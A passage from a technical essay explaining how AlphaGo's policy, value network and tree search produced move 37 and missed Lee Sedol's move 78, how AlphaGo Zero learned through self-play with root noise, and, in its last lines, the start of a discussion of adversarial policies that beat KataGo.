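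When the program adjusts its weights for a move in one position, it can also change the scores of moves in other positions. Under the update rule, the change in another move's score is, to a good approximation, proportional to the result of the game and to the overlap between the two moves' gradients. The overlap is large when both scores depend on the same weights in the same direction. In a lookup table, the overlap between different positions is always zero, so an update for one position leaves the scores in all others unchanged.

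Suppose a policy often plays the ordinary shoulder hit, against a stone on the third line, but gives the kind in move 37, against a stone on the fourth line, a probability of 0.0001. Suppose also that both moves' scores include a shared weight for pressing a stone down from the centre side. If the policy keeps winning with the third-line hit, training might raise that weight by 1. The odds of the fourth-line hit would then grow by a factor of about 2.7, even though no training game had contained one. Ten such increases would take it past even odds, as in the table, still without it being played. A real network has many more weights with conflicting effects, so the transfer would be weaker and harder to predict.

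The self-play results are good evidence of large-scale transfer. When the reward-trained policy played the imitation policy, each game soon reached a position that neither network had seen. A lookup table would have had no stored improvements for such positions, yet the reward-trained policy won more than 80% of the games. The published results for this stage are win rates, so they do not show which moves became more likely or whether any of them had been rare.

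The formal case for the selection claim is limited because it assumes a lookup table, where a move must be played before reward can favour it. In a shared network, reward for one move can raise the probability of a different move that the program has never played. With shared weights, Agarwal and colleagues' guarantees also come to depend on how well the network can represent the advantages and how well the positions the program visits cover those a good player would reach.

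Transfer depends on similarity, though, and similar moves are not always equally good. The same change that makes a fourth-line shoulder hit more likely where it works also makes it more likely where it only gives away territory. The program learns to tell these positions apart from the results of playing the move. This can be read as support for the selection claim, with generalisation supplying the variation and reward selecting from it. But variation and selection are much harder to separate here than in a lookup table, because the weights that determine which positions count as similar are partly a product of reward.

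### Learning to judge a position

DeepMind also used the results of self-play games to train the value network. For any position s, the network's target was the average result if the reward-trained policy played both sides from there to the end. The training program compared the network's estimate v(s) with the result z of one such game and reduced the squared error, (z - v(s))², by this rule:

Δw ∝ (z - v(s)) × ∂v(s) / ∂w

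If the estimate is 0.2, a win pushes it up with a strength of 0.8 and a loss pushes it down with a strength of 1.2. These pushes balance when 60% of games from similar positions end in wins, so an estimate of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning.

At first DeepMind trained the network on every position from complete human games, and it overfitted. Successive positions differ by one stone but have the same final result, so a network can do well on such data by memorising each game's result instead of learning something that applies to other games. The average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games the network had not seen.

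DeepMind fixed this by taking only one position from each game and generating more than 30 million new games to take them from. Each game had three phases:

1. The program picked a move number between 1 and 450 at random, and the imitation policy played both sides up to the move before it.
2. The program then played one legal move at random, with every legal move equally likely.
3. The reward-trained policy played both sides to the end, and the program saved the position just after the random move, together with the final result.

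The errors became 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The gap between the two errors, which is a better measure of memorising than the error on new positions alone, fell from 0.18 to 0.008. The lower error on new positions is not strong evidence by itself, because those positions came from self-play and may have been easier to predict than human games.

Because the second phase included a random move, the value network learned from the consequences of many moves that neither policy would have chosen. The program picked these moves at random, and reward then scored them. At move 37 of a game, about 325 points are empty, so the random step is about 30 times as likely to pick any particular one as a policy that gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the program spread its random moves evenly over the 450 move numbers, about 67,000 games had theirs at move 37, or some 200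 for each open point.

### Positions nobody has played

The value network, like the policy, shares its weights across positions, so it can evaluate a position that has never occurred. Silver and colleagues tested it on positions from human expert games, which were not in its self-play training data. They compared its predictions with the average result of 100 playouts from each position. The network was consistently more accurate than playouts by the crude, fast policy that AlphaGo used in its search. It was nearly as accurate as playouts by the full reward-trained policy and used 15,000 times less computation.

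The value network gave AlphaGo a way to favour moves that the policy had almost ruled out. The policy formula multiplies a move's old probability, so a rare move starts at a large disadvantage. The value network evaluates only the position after the move, so its estimate does not depend on how likely anyone was to play it. A strange move and a normal one that lead to equally good positions should get the same rating. During a match, the search still had to reach the position after the strange move before the network could rate it.

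Most of what AlphaGo learned from self-play also influenced its moves in Seoul through the value network, since the search took its priors from the imitation policy. AlphaGo played worse when DeepMind trained a value network on games by the imitation policy instead. So reward helped AlphaGo choose its moves, mainly by changing its estimates of where those moves would lead.

Those estimates described what would happen if the reward-trained policy finished the game, and its score against Pachi suggests that this policy alone was only a little stronger than a 2-dan amateur. The value network could therefore rate a position as lost when it could be won only with professional accuracy, as with the sacrifice in the earlier example. Both sides in the self-play games made mistakes, which would partly cancel in the average, but not in a position that is much harder for one side to play than for the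 other.

### Winning by half a point

The reward is 1 for a win and -1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose one move leads to a certain win by half a point, while another wins by 30 points 70% of the time and loses by 10 points the rest of the time. The second move has the better average margin, 18 points, but its average reward is only 0.4, compared with 1 for the first. A program trained on wins and losses should therefore choose the first move.

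Human players are also cautious when they are ahead, but AlphaGo's caution sometimes looked like a mistake. Younggil An, a professional commentator, called AlphaGo's move 80 in its first win over Lee Sedol "slack". In *Four More Games*, Anders Kierulf, the developer of the Go program SmartGo, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing Lee's remaining chances in that area. This was a guess, since Kierulf had no access to AlphaGo's evaluation of the move, but a program with this reward would be expected to play that way.

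Some of AlphaGo's other slack moves gave away points without making the win any safer. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to the win-or-lose reward, and their model of the winning chance shows why. In a simplified form it is an S-shaped function of the lead in points:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(-β × lead))

The number β is larger when the lead is more certain. With β = 1, losing one point lowers a player's chance of winning from 73% to 50% if the lead was one point, but only from 99.995% to 99.988% if it was ten. A small error in the value network's estimate would hide the second difference. The program then gains almost nothing by choosing the better move, and since most moves in the endgame lose points, a large lead tends to shrink. This doesn't show that the program prefers to win by a small margin.

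AlphaGo's caution when ahead follows from how DeepMind's engineers defined the reward, so they did not have to write a rule telling it to protect a lead. This is one of the clearer examples of reward shaping a style of play. The careless moves come from the same definition, but they are better described as something the reward did not correct.

A program that is far behind has a similar problem. If every move almost certainly loses, the expected reward is nearly the same for all of them, so the program has little reason to choose the one that loses by the fewest points. In the fourth game in Seoul, after Lee had taken the lead, AlphaGo made threats that a competent opponent could easily answer. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* gives moves 87 and 161 as examples. Each threat lost AlphaGo points or spoiled a later opportunity.

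Kierulf partly blames the search. AlphaGo's search could find the correct answer to a threat, but it also spent some simulations on lines in which Lee ignored the threat. It averaged those lines into its estimate, so a hopeless threat seemed to have a small chance of working. This small error could decide the move when all the alternatives looked lost, though it would rarely have mattered when a sound one was available. AlphaGo resigned only when it estimated its chance of winning at below 10%, so it could keep playing such moves for some time.

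SmartGo avoids these moves by secretly adjusting komi until the program estimates that it has a good chance of winning. It then plays sensible moves and waits for the opponent to make a mistake. Kierulf doubted that this would work for AlphaGo, and he was probably right, because DeepMind had trained the value network only for a komi of 7.5 points. Morandin and colleagues expect that rewarding the margin directly would make training unstable, because a single point can change the winner. They instead trained their program on games with many values of komi, so that it learned to estimate the lead as well as the chance of winning.

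## Tree search and how AlphaGo came to play move 37

AlphaGo found move 37 by searching during the game, using networks that DeepMind had finished training before the match in Seoul began. The search follows a rule short enough to work through by hand.

### One simulation

AlphaGo searched a tree of positions. The root was the current position on the board, and each legal move led to a new position. For each move, the program stored the move's prior P, the number n of simulations that had passed through it, and the average Q of the evaluations those simulations returned. Q ranged from -1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, from the point of view of the player making the move, so 0 meant an even game and an increase of 0.02 meant one more percentage point of winning chance.

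Each simulation had four steps:

1. Selection. The program went down the tree from the root. At each position it followed the move with the highest total of Q + c·P·√N/(1+n), where N is the number of simulations that had already passed through that position and c is a constant that the engineers chose.
2. Expansion. Once about 40 simulations had reached the end of the same path, the program added the next position to the tree, and the policy network gave each legal move there a prior.
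3. Evaluation. The value network estimated the result from the position at the end of the path, and a fast, crude policy played the game out from there. The two results counted equally.
4. Backup. The program went back along the path to the root, adding 1 to each n and working the new evaluation into each Q.

The second part of the selection rule is an exploration bonus. In the version that played Fan Hui, c was 5, which *Learning to Play* describes as a considerable amount of exploration compared with earlier Go programs. After 100 simulations, an untried move with a prior of 40% has a bonus of 20, far above any possible Q, so the search is certain to try it early. If 50 of those 100 simulations have gone through the move, its bonus is only about 0.4, and Q begins to matter. An untried move with a tiny prior starts with almost no bonus, but the bonus slowly rises because N keeps growing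 while the move's n stays at 0.

Silver and colleagues give a shorter formula in the main text of the AlphaGo paper, with the bonus proportional to P/(1+n). The square root of N appears only in the methods section. This factor makes a large difference to a move like move 37, because without it the bonus of an untried move would stay tiny however long the search ran.

When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, Q. A move with three visits can have a high Q by luck, but a move gets thousands of visits only if its Q stays high. If the most-visited move didn't also have the highest Q, the match version searched for longer, which gave a good move found late in the search time to gain visits.

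### Who reported the 1 in 10,000

Move 37 surprised DeepMind's own staff. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, was watching in the London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the game. In an account he wrote for *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Lanctot recalls that Baker was taken aback and said he would not expect such a move in a human game. The people in the room spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan behind it could be.

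David Silver knew no more than they did during the game. Afterwards he returned to AlphaGo's control room in the Seoul hotel and looked up the calculations behind the move. He described them to the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote about them in a Wired article that a blog reposted as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). AlphaGo had calculated a one-in-ten-thousand probability that a human would play the move, a figure Google repeated after the match.

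Silver told Metz that this probability is how AlphaGo "guides the moves it considers". The prior, P, serves that purpose, so the figure came from the imitation policy, as Dean's later account confirms.

The one-in-ten-thousand figure is imprecise and is best read as "almost never". Metz concludes from it that no professional would play the move, but the network had learned from amateurs on an internet server, so it estimated what those players would do. Silver and colleagues tested how often the network's first choice matched the human move, which is little evidence of how accurate its smallest probabilities were. The program also gave the network the board in one of eight orientations, picked at random, and the network's output varied a little between them.

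AlphaGo chose move 37 despite the low estimated probability that a human would play it. In the selection rule, a low prior probability counts against a move, and nothing in the rule favors a move for being unlike human play. Metz's article also opens with the claim that AlphaGo knew the move would make no sense to people and played it anyway, which gets the role of this probability backwards.

### How a move with a tiny prior can win

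With c at 5 and P at 0.0001, an untried move's bonus is 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after 1,000,000. Even the larger bonus only gets the move a first visit. After that the bonus halves and keeps shrinking with each further visit, so the move can become the most visited only if its Q is high.

These constants come from the October 2015 match against Fan Hui. DeepMind improved the networks and the search before the Seoul match and may have changed the constants too, so the calculations here illustrate the mechanism but do not reconstruct move 37.

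The prior that entered the formula may also have been larger than 0.0001. Silver and colleagues list a "softmax temperature" of 0.67 and write it as an exponent on the policy. Read literally, this means the program raised every probability to the power 0.67, which evens them out, and then rescaled them to add up to 1. The exponent turns 0.0001 into about 0.002. With 325 legal moves, the prior after rescaling would be between 0.0003 and 0.002, depending on how the policy had spread the rest of its probability. Leela Chess Zero has a similar setting, according to *Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, a forum post introducing another open-source version of AlphaZero.

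The paper does not explain in words which way its temperature setting works, and in many programs a temperature below 1 does the opposite, making large probabilities larger and small ones smaller. That would have cut the prior of move 37 to perhaps two in a million. The bonus would then be only 0.01 after a million simulations, and it is hard to see how the search would have reached the move unless AlphaGo rated its position as level or behind. The literal reading better fits what happened in the game. It is also possible that the figure Silver read out already included this adjustment.

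The search also needs a Q value for moves it has never tried. Silver and colleagues start each new move with zero visits and a total value of zero, which leaves the average undefined. The natural reading is that AlphaGo used 0, which represents an even game, as DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, did. A different starting value would greatly change how long the search takes to try a move for the first time. Suppose AlphaGo's favourite move has a prior of 50% and a steady Q of 0.1, meaning a 55% chance of winning, and has received nearly all the simulations so far.

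| Q given to an untried move | First visit if the prior is 0.0001 | First visit if the prior is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, as good as the favourite | After about 5,000 simulations | After about 500 |
| 0, an even game | After about 50,000 | After about 1,200 |
| -1, a certain loss | After about 4.8 million | After about 49,000 |

Now suppose the surprising move turns out to have a Q of 0.16, a 58% chance of winning. In the middle row, with a prior of 0.0001, once the search had tried the move, it would send nearly every later simulation there. The move would overtake the favourite after about 100,000 simulations in total, or about 7,000 with a prior of 0.001. DeepMind has put AlphaGo's speed at about 60,000 positions a second, so even the slower case would take about two seconds.

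A small lead in Q can also be enough. After a million simulations, a favourite with a prior of 50% keeps an advantage of only about 0.005 over a rival with the same number of visits, which is a quarter of a percentage point of winning chance. A low prior can keep the search from trying a move for a long time, but it has little effect once the search has tried the move.

The example is simplified. A real search compares dozens of moves, and its estimates of their values change as it reads further ahead. A move may look poor at first because the search has not yet found the right follow-up, and the search then examines other moves before returning to it. If Wu is right that move 37's main follow-ups were easy to see, the search did not have to find a long, unlikely sequence before the move began to look good.

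### Where the high value came from

Bailey attributes the move's high value to the value network's training on self-play games, because AlphaGo's other source of evaluations, the fast policy, had learned from human games.

The conclusion may be right, but the argument doesn't fully support it. The fast policy played both sides from positions after move 37 to the end of the game, and the program counted who won. A human-like player can win more games from a position it would not have chosen to enter. If the black stone on the fifth line helped in the fighting that followed, the playouts could have shown that too. They were crude, since the fast policy's first choice matched the human move only 24% of the time, but they made up half of Q. For example, a value network estimate of 0.3 and a playout average of 0 would have given a Q of 0.15.

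The value network is still more likely to be the main cause. Move 37 gave up territory for influence that would become useful much later, and a crude policy playing out the next hundred moves would probably waste such an advantage. DeepMind had also trained the Seoul version's value network on the results of quick games played by the whole program, including search, instead of games played by the reward-trained policy alone. Its estimates therefore reflected stronger play than those of the version that beat Fan Hui.

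In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Silver attributes AlphaGo's originality to self-play. He says the program keeps trying things and keeps what works, so millions of small discoveries accumulate until some are new to humans. This fully describes AlphaGo Zero. In the version that played Lee, these discoveries could change how the program rated a position, but the moves it looked at first still came from human games. Silver told Metz that AlphaGo had found move 37 through "introspection and analysis". The program did this by combining values learned before the match with a search during it.

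### Why the priors came from human moves

AlphaGo played better with priors from the imitation policy, even though the reward-trained policy was clearly stronger without search.

A network's playing strength without search is a poor guide to how useful it is in a search. Silver and colleagues also tested a larger imitation network that averaged its output over all eight orientations of the board. Without search, it won 69% of games against AlphaGo's standard policy network, but it won only 5% when each network guided AlphaGo's search. The larger network took 55 milliseconds to evaluate a position, compared with under 5 for the standard one, so the search could make far fewer evaluations.

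The reward-trained policy had the same design as the imitation policy and ran just as fast, so it must have done worse because of the probabilities it assigned to moves. Reward training seems to concentrate these probabilities on a single move.

That would hurt because of how the selection rule works. Suppose the obvious move in a position has a Q of 0.1 and a less obvious one is better. If a policy gives them 60% and 10%, the search tries the second move within the first ten simulations. If it gives them 99% and 0.1%, the search first tries the second move after about 1,900. That delay is short at the root, but many positions a few moves further down the tree receive only a few dozen simulations in the entire search. There, a search using the second policy would never try the better move. The policy that is more often right by itself can therefore do more damage when it is wrong, because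 the search has less chance to correct the error.

Training on human games led AlphaGo to consider a variety of the moves that people play, but also to give little weight to moves that people avoid. It is unknown whether the reward-trained policy also gave little weight to move 37, because DeepMind's accounts of the move include only the estimated probability that a human would play it.

### Would AlphaGo have played it again?

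Bailey's question about whether move 37 was inevitable can be read in two ways. The first is whether AlphaGo would have played the move if DeepMind had trained it again from the start. There is no reason to expect that, because training picked positions and opponents at random, and a second set of networks could have rated the position differently. The second, narrower question is whether the same networks would have chosen the move again on the same board.

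According to the methods section, AlphaGo always followed the move with the highest total within the tree, and when the search ended it always played the most-visited move. Bailey believed instead that it drew moves at random from the policy's probabilities as it searched. Some related programs do add random noise to the priors at the root, but for training. Leela Chess Zero adds it in self-play games and leaves it out in matches, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

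Chance still entered AlphaGo's search in smaller ways. The fast policy picked its playout moves at random, and the program picked a random orientation of the board for each evaluation. The search also ran on many processors at once (1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors in the version that played Fan Hui), and the order in which they returned results would have varied from one run to the next. AlphaGo counted each unfinished simulation as three lost games so that the others would explore different moves. The timing of results could therefore affect when an unlikely move got its first visit.

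Over a long search most of this averages out. Playouts return +1 or -1, so after 10,000 of them the typical random error in their average is about 0.01. Playouts supply half of Q, so this adds about 0.005 to the error in Q. A second search would almost certainly have chosen move 37 again if AlphaGo rated it several hundredths above the other moves, but could have chosen a different move if the lead was a few thousandths. Metz's article gives the prior but not these values. KataGo rates other moves in the position about as highly, which makes a narrow lead plausible, although AlphaGo's ratings may have been further apart.

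Bailey also wondered whether the search might never have tried the move. A long enough search always will, because the bonus for an untried move grows without limit, but a search of limited length might not. The table shows how much this depends on settings unrelated to the move's quality. With a prior of 0.0001 and untried moves scored as losses, AlphaGo would have needed more than a minute at 60,000 positions a second to try move 37 once.

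### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee's win in the fourth game depended on a move that AlphaGo's search seems to have missed. Playing White, he wedged a stone between black stones in the centre of the board on move 78. Google put the chance of this move being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

The same prior had a worse effect here because of where the move was in the tree. When AlphaGo was choosing move 37, that move was at the root, so every simulation added to its bonus. When AlphaGo was choosing move 77, Lee's reply was one level below the root, so only simulations that passed through the right move 77 added to its bonus. When AlphaGo was choosing move 75, the reply was three levels down. If 1% of a million simulations reached the position before the wedge, a reply with a prior of 0.0001 would have had a bonus of 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the root. This kind of search is therefore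 more likely to find a surprising move for the player using it than a surprising reply by the opponent.

Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose that 10,000 simulations have passed through a position with an average value of 0.4 for AlphaGo, and the search then finds a reply that lowers the value to -0.6. The search must visit that reply about 6,700 times before the average falls to 0. Until then AlphaGo appears to be ahead, and if the search ends first, the program plays the move that allows the reply.

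*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a proposal for documenting systems of this kind, lists move 78 among AlphaGo's known failures and says that the search was designed to prune moves it rated as irrelevant. AlphaGo kept every legal move in the tree and would have reached each of them eventually, so "prune" is a little too strong. But when the search runs out of time before visiting a move, the effect is the same as pruning it.

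Neglect of unlikely moves explains how AlphaGo allowed the wedge, but not the moves that followed. Once Lee's stone was on the board, the search started from a position that included it, so the probability of a human playing it no longer mattered. Yet *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* notes that experts considered AlphaGo's moves from 79 to 87 poor. Even if Black had a good answer to the wedge, AlphaGo did not find it. Either its evaluations of the new positions were wrong or its search was overlooking further unlikely moves. The paper attributes the poor moves to short-sighted search, but it also says that move 78, the wedge, was too far outside earlier game situations for AlphaGo to judge its importance accurately.

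The treatment of untried moves may have added to the trouble later in the game. If AlphaGo scored them as 0, then once it evaluated its position as losing, every untried move looked better than the ones it had examined. The search would then have wasted simulations on moves to which the policy rightly gave low probabilities, although the same setting can help in other positions by giving a neglected move a chance.

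### Which part did what

Move 37 was legal under the rules of Go, as were about 325 other moves at that point in the game. The prior ranked it very low, but the search visited it anyway, either because its bonus kept growing or because an accident of timing led to an early visit. After that, the decision depended on Q. Reward affected the choice only through Q, by way of the value network's training and the scoring of the playouts.

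*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes the roles of evaluations and priors in AlphaGo Zero in much the same way. Only the evaluations go into the Q values that eventually decide the move, but the priors are equally important because they keep the search away from weak moves. The human prior was an obstacle to finding move 37, but it made the search practical for the rest of the game, since a program that searched all 325 moves equally could not have looked far ahead on any of them.

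The size of the obstacle depended on what the policy was trained on. KataGo's policy, which learned from its own searches instead of human games, gave move 37 a prior of 25%, and with that prior the selection rule would pick the move within the first few simulations.

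## Learning from self-play without human games

AlphaGo Lee learned its priors from human games, so its search began with the moves people play. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, so its priors came from its own earlier searches. A move that starts out very unlikely can then become the program's usual choice.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the final result. DeepMind started the network with random weights. Silver and colleagues then repeated four steps:

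1. Search. In each position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations with nearly the same selection rule as AlphaGo. The network supplied both the priors and the evaluations, and there were no quick playouts.
2. Play. For the first 30 moves of the game, the program picked its move at random in proportion to the visits each move had received. After that it always played the most-visited move.
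3. Score. When the game ended, the program recorded the result z for every position in it, +1 if the player to move went on to win and -1 if that player lost.
4. Train. The training program adjusted the network so that p moved towards each move's share of the visits and v moved towards z.

A search usually picks better moves than the network alone because it checks where the moves lead. The network learns to copy the search, so its own moves get closer to that quality without searching. The next round of searches then starts from better priors and evaluations, and can improve on them again.

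The evaluations of a random network are worthless, so the loop gets its first reliable information from finished games, which the program scores by the rules of Go. Even in games between random players, the side with more stones on the board near the end tends to win, and a network can learn this quickly. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played mainly to capture stones, much as human beginners do.

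Every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind tested the latest network in 400 games against the best one so far. The latest network took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. DeepMind dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always used its latest network.

### How the result reaches the policy

For each position, the training program reduces a single number, the loss:

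loss = (z - v)² - Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term is the error in the estimated result, as in AlphaGo's value network. In the middle term, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and the sum runs over all moves. This term is smallest when p equals π. The remaining term, where c is 0.0001, penalises large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

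In AlphaGo Zero's loss function, the game's result z appears only in the squared term. The policy's target is π, which the program set during the game, before the result was known. Suppose the program lost a game in which it played a move that had a prior of 50% and received 80% of the search visits. Training on π makes that move more likely, because 80% is above 50%, whereas a policy gradient would make it less likely because the program lost.

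The defeat affects the policy later, by lowering the network's value estimates for the positions in that game and similar ones. Future searches then give the move lower values and fewer visits, and training shifts the policy toward those lower visit counts. The defeat also has a faster, less systematic effect on the policy. Because the two outputs share most of their weights, a change that corrects v also shifts p a little.

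The middle term pushes a move's score by π - p, so a move with a prior of 0.0001 that gets 80% of the visits is pushed by almost 0.8. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies the average push by the move's own probability, so the same move would receive at most about 0.0002. AlphaGo Zero's policy can therefore adopt a rare move quickly, provided the search visits it.

If the search finds no difference in value between the moves, the policy hardly changes. Wu points out that visits are then roughly proportional to the priors, so the network is trained to output nearly the same priors again. He adds that small searches also seldom depart far from the priors, so the policy learns best from large ones.

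The value output has much less to learn from than the policy output, because a game of 250 moves supplies 250 sets of visit counts but only one result. KataGo reduces this imbalance by choosing most of its moves with a quick search and recording only those chosen with a full search, so the same computing time produces more games and more results.

### Noise at the root

A search that follows the priors can miss a good move that the network rates as very unlikely, and training on that search would then preserve the mistake. AlphaGo Zero therefore added random noise to the priors at the root:

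noisy prior = 0.75 × p + 0.25 × η

The η values are random numbers, one for each move, that add up to 1. The program drew new ones for each search from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting a total at random. Its parameter, 0.03, makes the split very uneven. Of the 362 possible moves on an empty Go board, counting a pass, typically only about two each get more than a tenth of the total.

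A move with a prior of 0.0001 receives an average of 1/362 of the noise, so its average prior after noise is 0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25/362, or about 0.0008. In most draws the move gets almost no noise, but in about 0.6% of draws, or one search in 170, its prior rises above 0.025, which is 250 times its original value.

The size of that jump determines whether the search tries the move at all. Suppose the favourite has a prior of 50% and a value that stays at 0.1, and the unlikely move is really worth 0.16. DeepMind did not publish AlphaGo Zero's exploration constant, so this example uses KataGo's, which is 1.1. The example ignores all other moves and scores untried moves as 0.

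| Prior after noise | Share of draws at least this high | First visit | Share of 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (no noise) | n/a | After about 840,000 simulations | None |
| 0.0008 | 9% | After about 15,000 | None |
| 0.005 | 4% | After about 470 | About 70% |
| 0.025 | 0.6% | After about 40 | About 80% |

AlphaGo's search in Seoul was long enough to reach some moves with tiny prior probabilities. AlphaGo Zero's training searches lasted 0.4 seconds, which was too short to reach them unaided, so random noise added to the priors led the search to try such moves.

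DeepMind set the parameter higher for games with fewer legal moves, using 0.3 for chess and 0.15 for shogi. A typical chess position has about a tenth as many legal moves as a Go position, so even with the higher value, the noise still favours only a few moves at a time.

Roitblat compared reward with natural selection, but nothing in the policy-gradient rule corresponds to mutation. Root noise comes closer, although it changes which moves the search examines and not the network's weights. The search can still reject the moves it examines because of the noise.

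### From one visit to a habit

Suppose the position in this example comes up once in each of the 25,000 self-play games AlphaGo Zero played per round, as a common opening position might. In about 5% of those games, the noise would be large enough for the search to try the move, and the move would usually get most of the visits. Averaged over all 25,000 games, the move would get about 4% of the visits.

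If the network matched that average exactly, the move's prior would rise from 0.01% to about 4% in one round. Every search in the next round would then try the move within the first few dozen simulations, without relying on luck, and give it about 80% of the visits. The network would learn to match that share too.

Real training was slower because the program drew its positions from the latest 500,000 games. One new round made up only a twentieth of that data, so the average target would first rise to about 0.2%. That is still 20 times the original prior, and it makes the move easier to find in the next round.

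This example also assumes that the network already evaluates the move accurately, which it often will not. In informal tests, Wu noticed that a good move suggested by noise could get a bad first evaluation, and the search then dropped it. If the network wrongly rates the unlikely move at -0.2, the move gets only three of the 1,600 visits, even with a noisy prior of 0.025.

Those few visits still matter early in the game, because the program picks its first 30 moves in proportion to visits. By the same arithmetic, it would play the undervalued move in about one game per round. The program then trains its value estimate on the result of that game. If such games keep ending in wins, the estimate rises and later searches return to the move. After move 30, the program never plays a move with three visits, so at move 37, for example, the network would have to learn the move's value from similar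 positions elsewhere.

KataGo gives such moves more visits. Once the search has tried a move at the root, it must keep visiting that move up to a minimum number of times, the square root of 2 × (noisy prior) × (total root visits so far). With a noisy prior of 0.025 and 1,000 root visits, the minimum is about seven.

Most moves that the search tries because of noise are bad, and a policy trained on the raw visit counts would learn to predict the wasted visits too. KataGo subtracts the forced visits from the training target unless the search found the move good enough to justify them. In Wu's comparison, this lowered the probability that the policy gave to many bad moves near the edge of the board.

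### Scale and results

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero from scratch, the second with a network twice as deep. The AlphaZero figures here come from the 2017 preprint.

| Training run | Length | Self-play games | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 800 |
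| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 800 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 800 |

AlphaZero's training times were short because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* gives a training time of about 13 days for the final version in Go. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) estimates that this run used roughly 1.5 million chip-hours, which matches 5,000 chips running for 13 days. KataGo later reached top strength with far less computation. Its main run in the 2019 paper took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games.

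The smaller AlphaGo Zero passed the rating of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind matched the two programs with the same two-hour time limits, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games. It ran on one machine with four of Google's chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo Zero also had a newer kind of network, so the score does not measure the effect of self-play alone.

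The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master. In the preprint, AlphaZero beat the three-day version by 60 games to 40, even though AlphaZero did not use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

### Corner sequences that came and went

AlphaGo Zero's games show its progress during self-play training. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of influence, territory and which groups live or die. At 70 hours, it played a balanced game with several battles across the board, which White won by half a point.

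AlphaGo Zero learned some things in a different order from people. Beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. A person needs only to see that the same two moves keep repeating. AlphaGo Zero probably took longer because a ladder can run across the whole board before its result becomes clear, which is too far for a short search with poor priors to follow.

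Silver and colleagues recorded when each of five human corner sequences (joseki), including the well-known and complicated small avalanche, first appeared in self-play. A first appearance is weak evidence that the program had learned a sequence, since it might occur once by chance. Their charts also show how often each sequence occurred over time, on scales that go no higher than 0.4%. The program used these joseki, but it did not play any of them in most games.

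After 10 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most common corner play was a weak move. At 47 hours, it was a form of the 3-3 invasion that human professionals also play. AlphaGo Zero later found a new variation of that invasion and eventually played it more often than the earlier form.

During training, the program found the human sequence without using human games, then moved away from it. Silver and colleagues chart similar changes in AlphaZero's chess openings, some of which it played more often for a time during self-play and then less often.

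These histories come from single training runs. In another run, the program might have found the sequences in a different order or ended up playing different ones most often. DeepMind's charts also do not show why the program abandoned a sequence. It may have found a refutation or a slightly better alternative.

### An opponent that improves

The reward rule stayed the same throughout training, but the moves that earned the reward changed because the opponent was always a recent version of the same program. Ten hours into training, a weak corner move could still win games because the opponent could not yet punish it. Once the program had learned to punish the move, it could do so as either colour, and the move started to lose games.

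A move can also become stronger as the program improves. Once the program has learned the accurate follow-up that a sacrifice needs, the sacrifice begins to win, and a search that had rejected it will start to explore it.

An equal opponent also makes each result more informative. Suppose a change in play adds 20 Elo points. Against an equal, it raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. Against an opponent who wins 99% of the time, it raises the chance from 1% to about 1.1%, and detecting the difference takes more than 20 times as many games. A beginner that trained only against AlphaGo Lee would lose nearly every game and learn very little. In self-play, the opponent is about equal in strength throughout training.

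A program that learns to beat recent versions of itself may not improve against other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always adapts to beat the last opponent cycles through the same three moves. *GARIP* (2026) tests for this in several small board games by freezing a program trained through plain self-play and then training a new opponent to beat it. In Connect Four, the new opponent's win rate stayed at 79% however long the original program had trained. In another game, it fell from 52% to 28% with longer training, so whether self-play gets stuck in a cycle depends on the game.

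Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the swings or forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Smaller projects have had more trouble. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026), which applies the method to a Viking board game in which one side attacks and the other defends, lists forgetting among the main difficulties. For 75 rounds, both sides won 70–80% of their games against past versions. By round 100, the attackers were winning 86% and the defenders 52%, either because the rules favour attackers or because defending is harder to learn.

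AlphaGo Zero's smooth rating curve is limited evidence of improvement, because the ratings came from games between versions of the same program. A weakness that every version shared would not lower any of their ratings.

### The cyclic-group attack

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed a weakness in KataGo by training a program that beat it in almost every game, although weak amateurs could easily beat that program.

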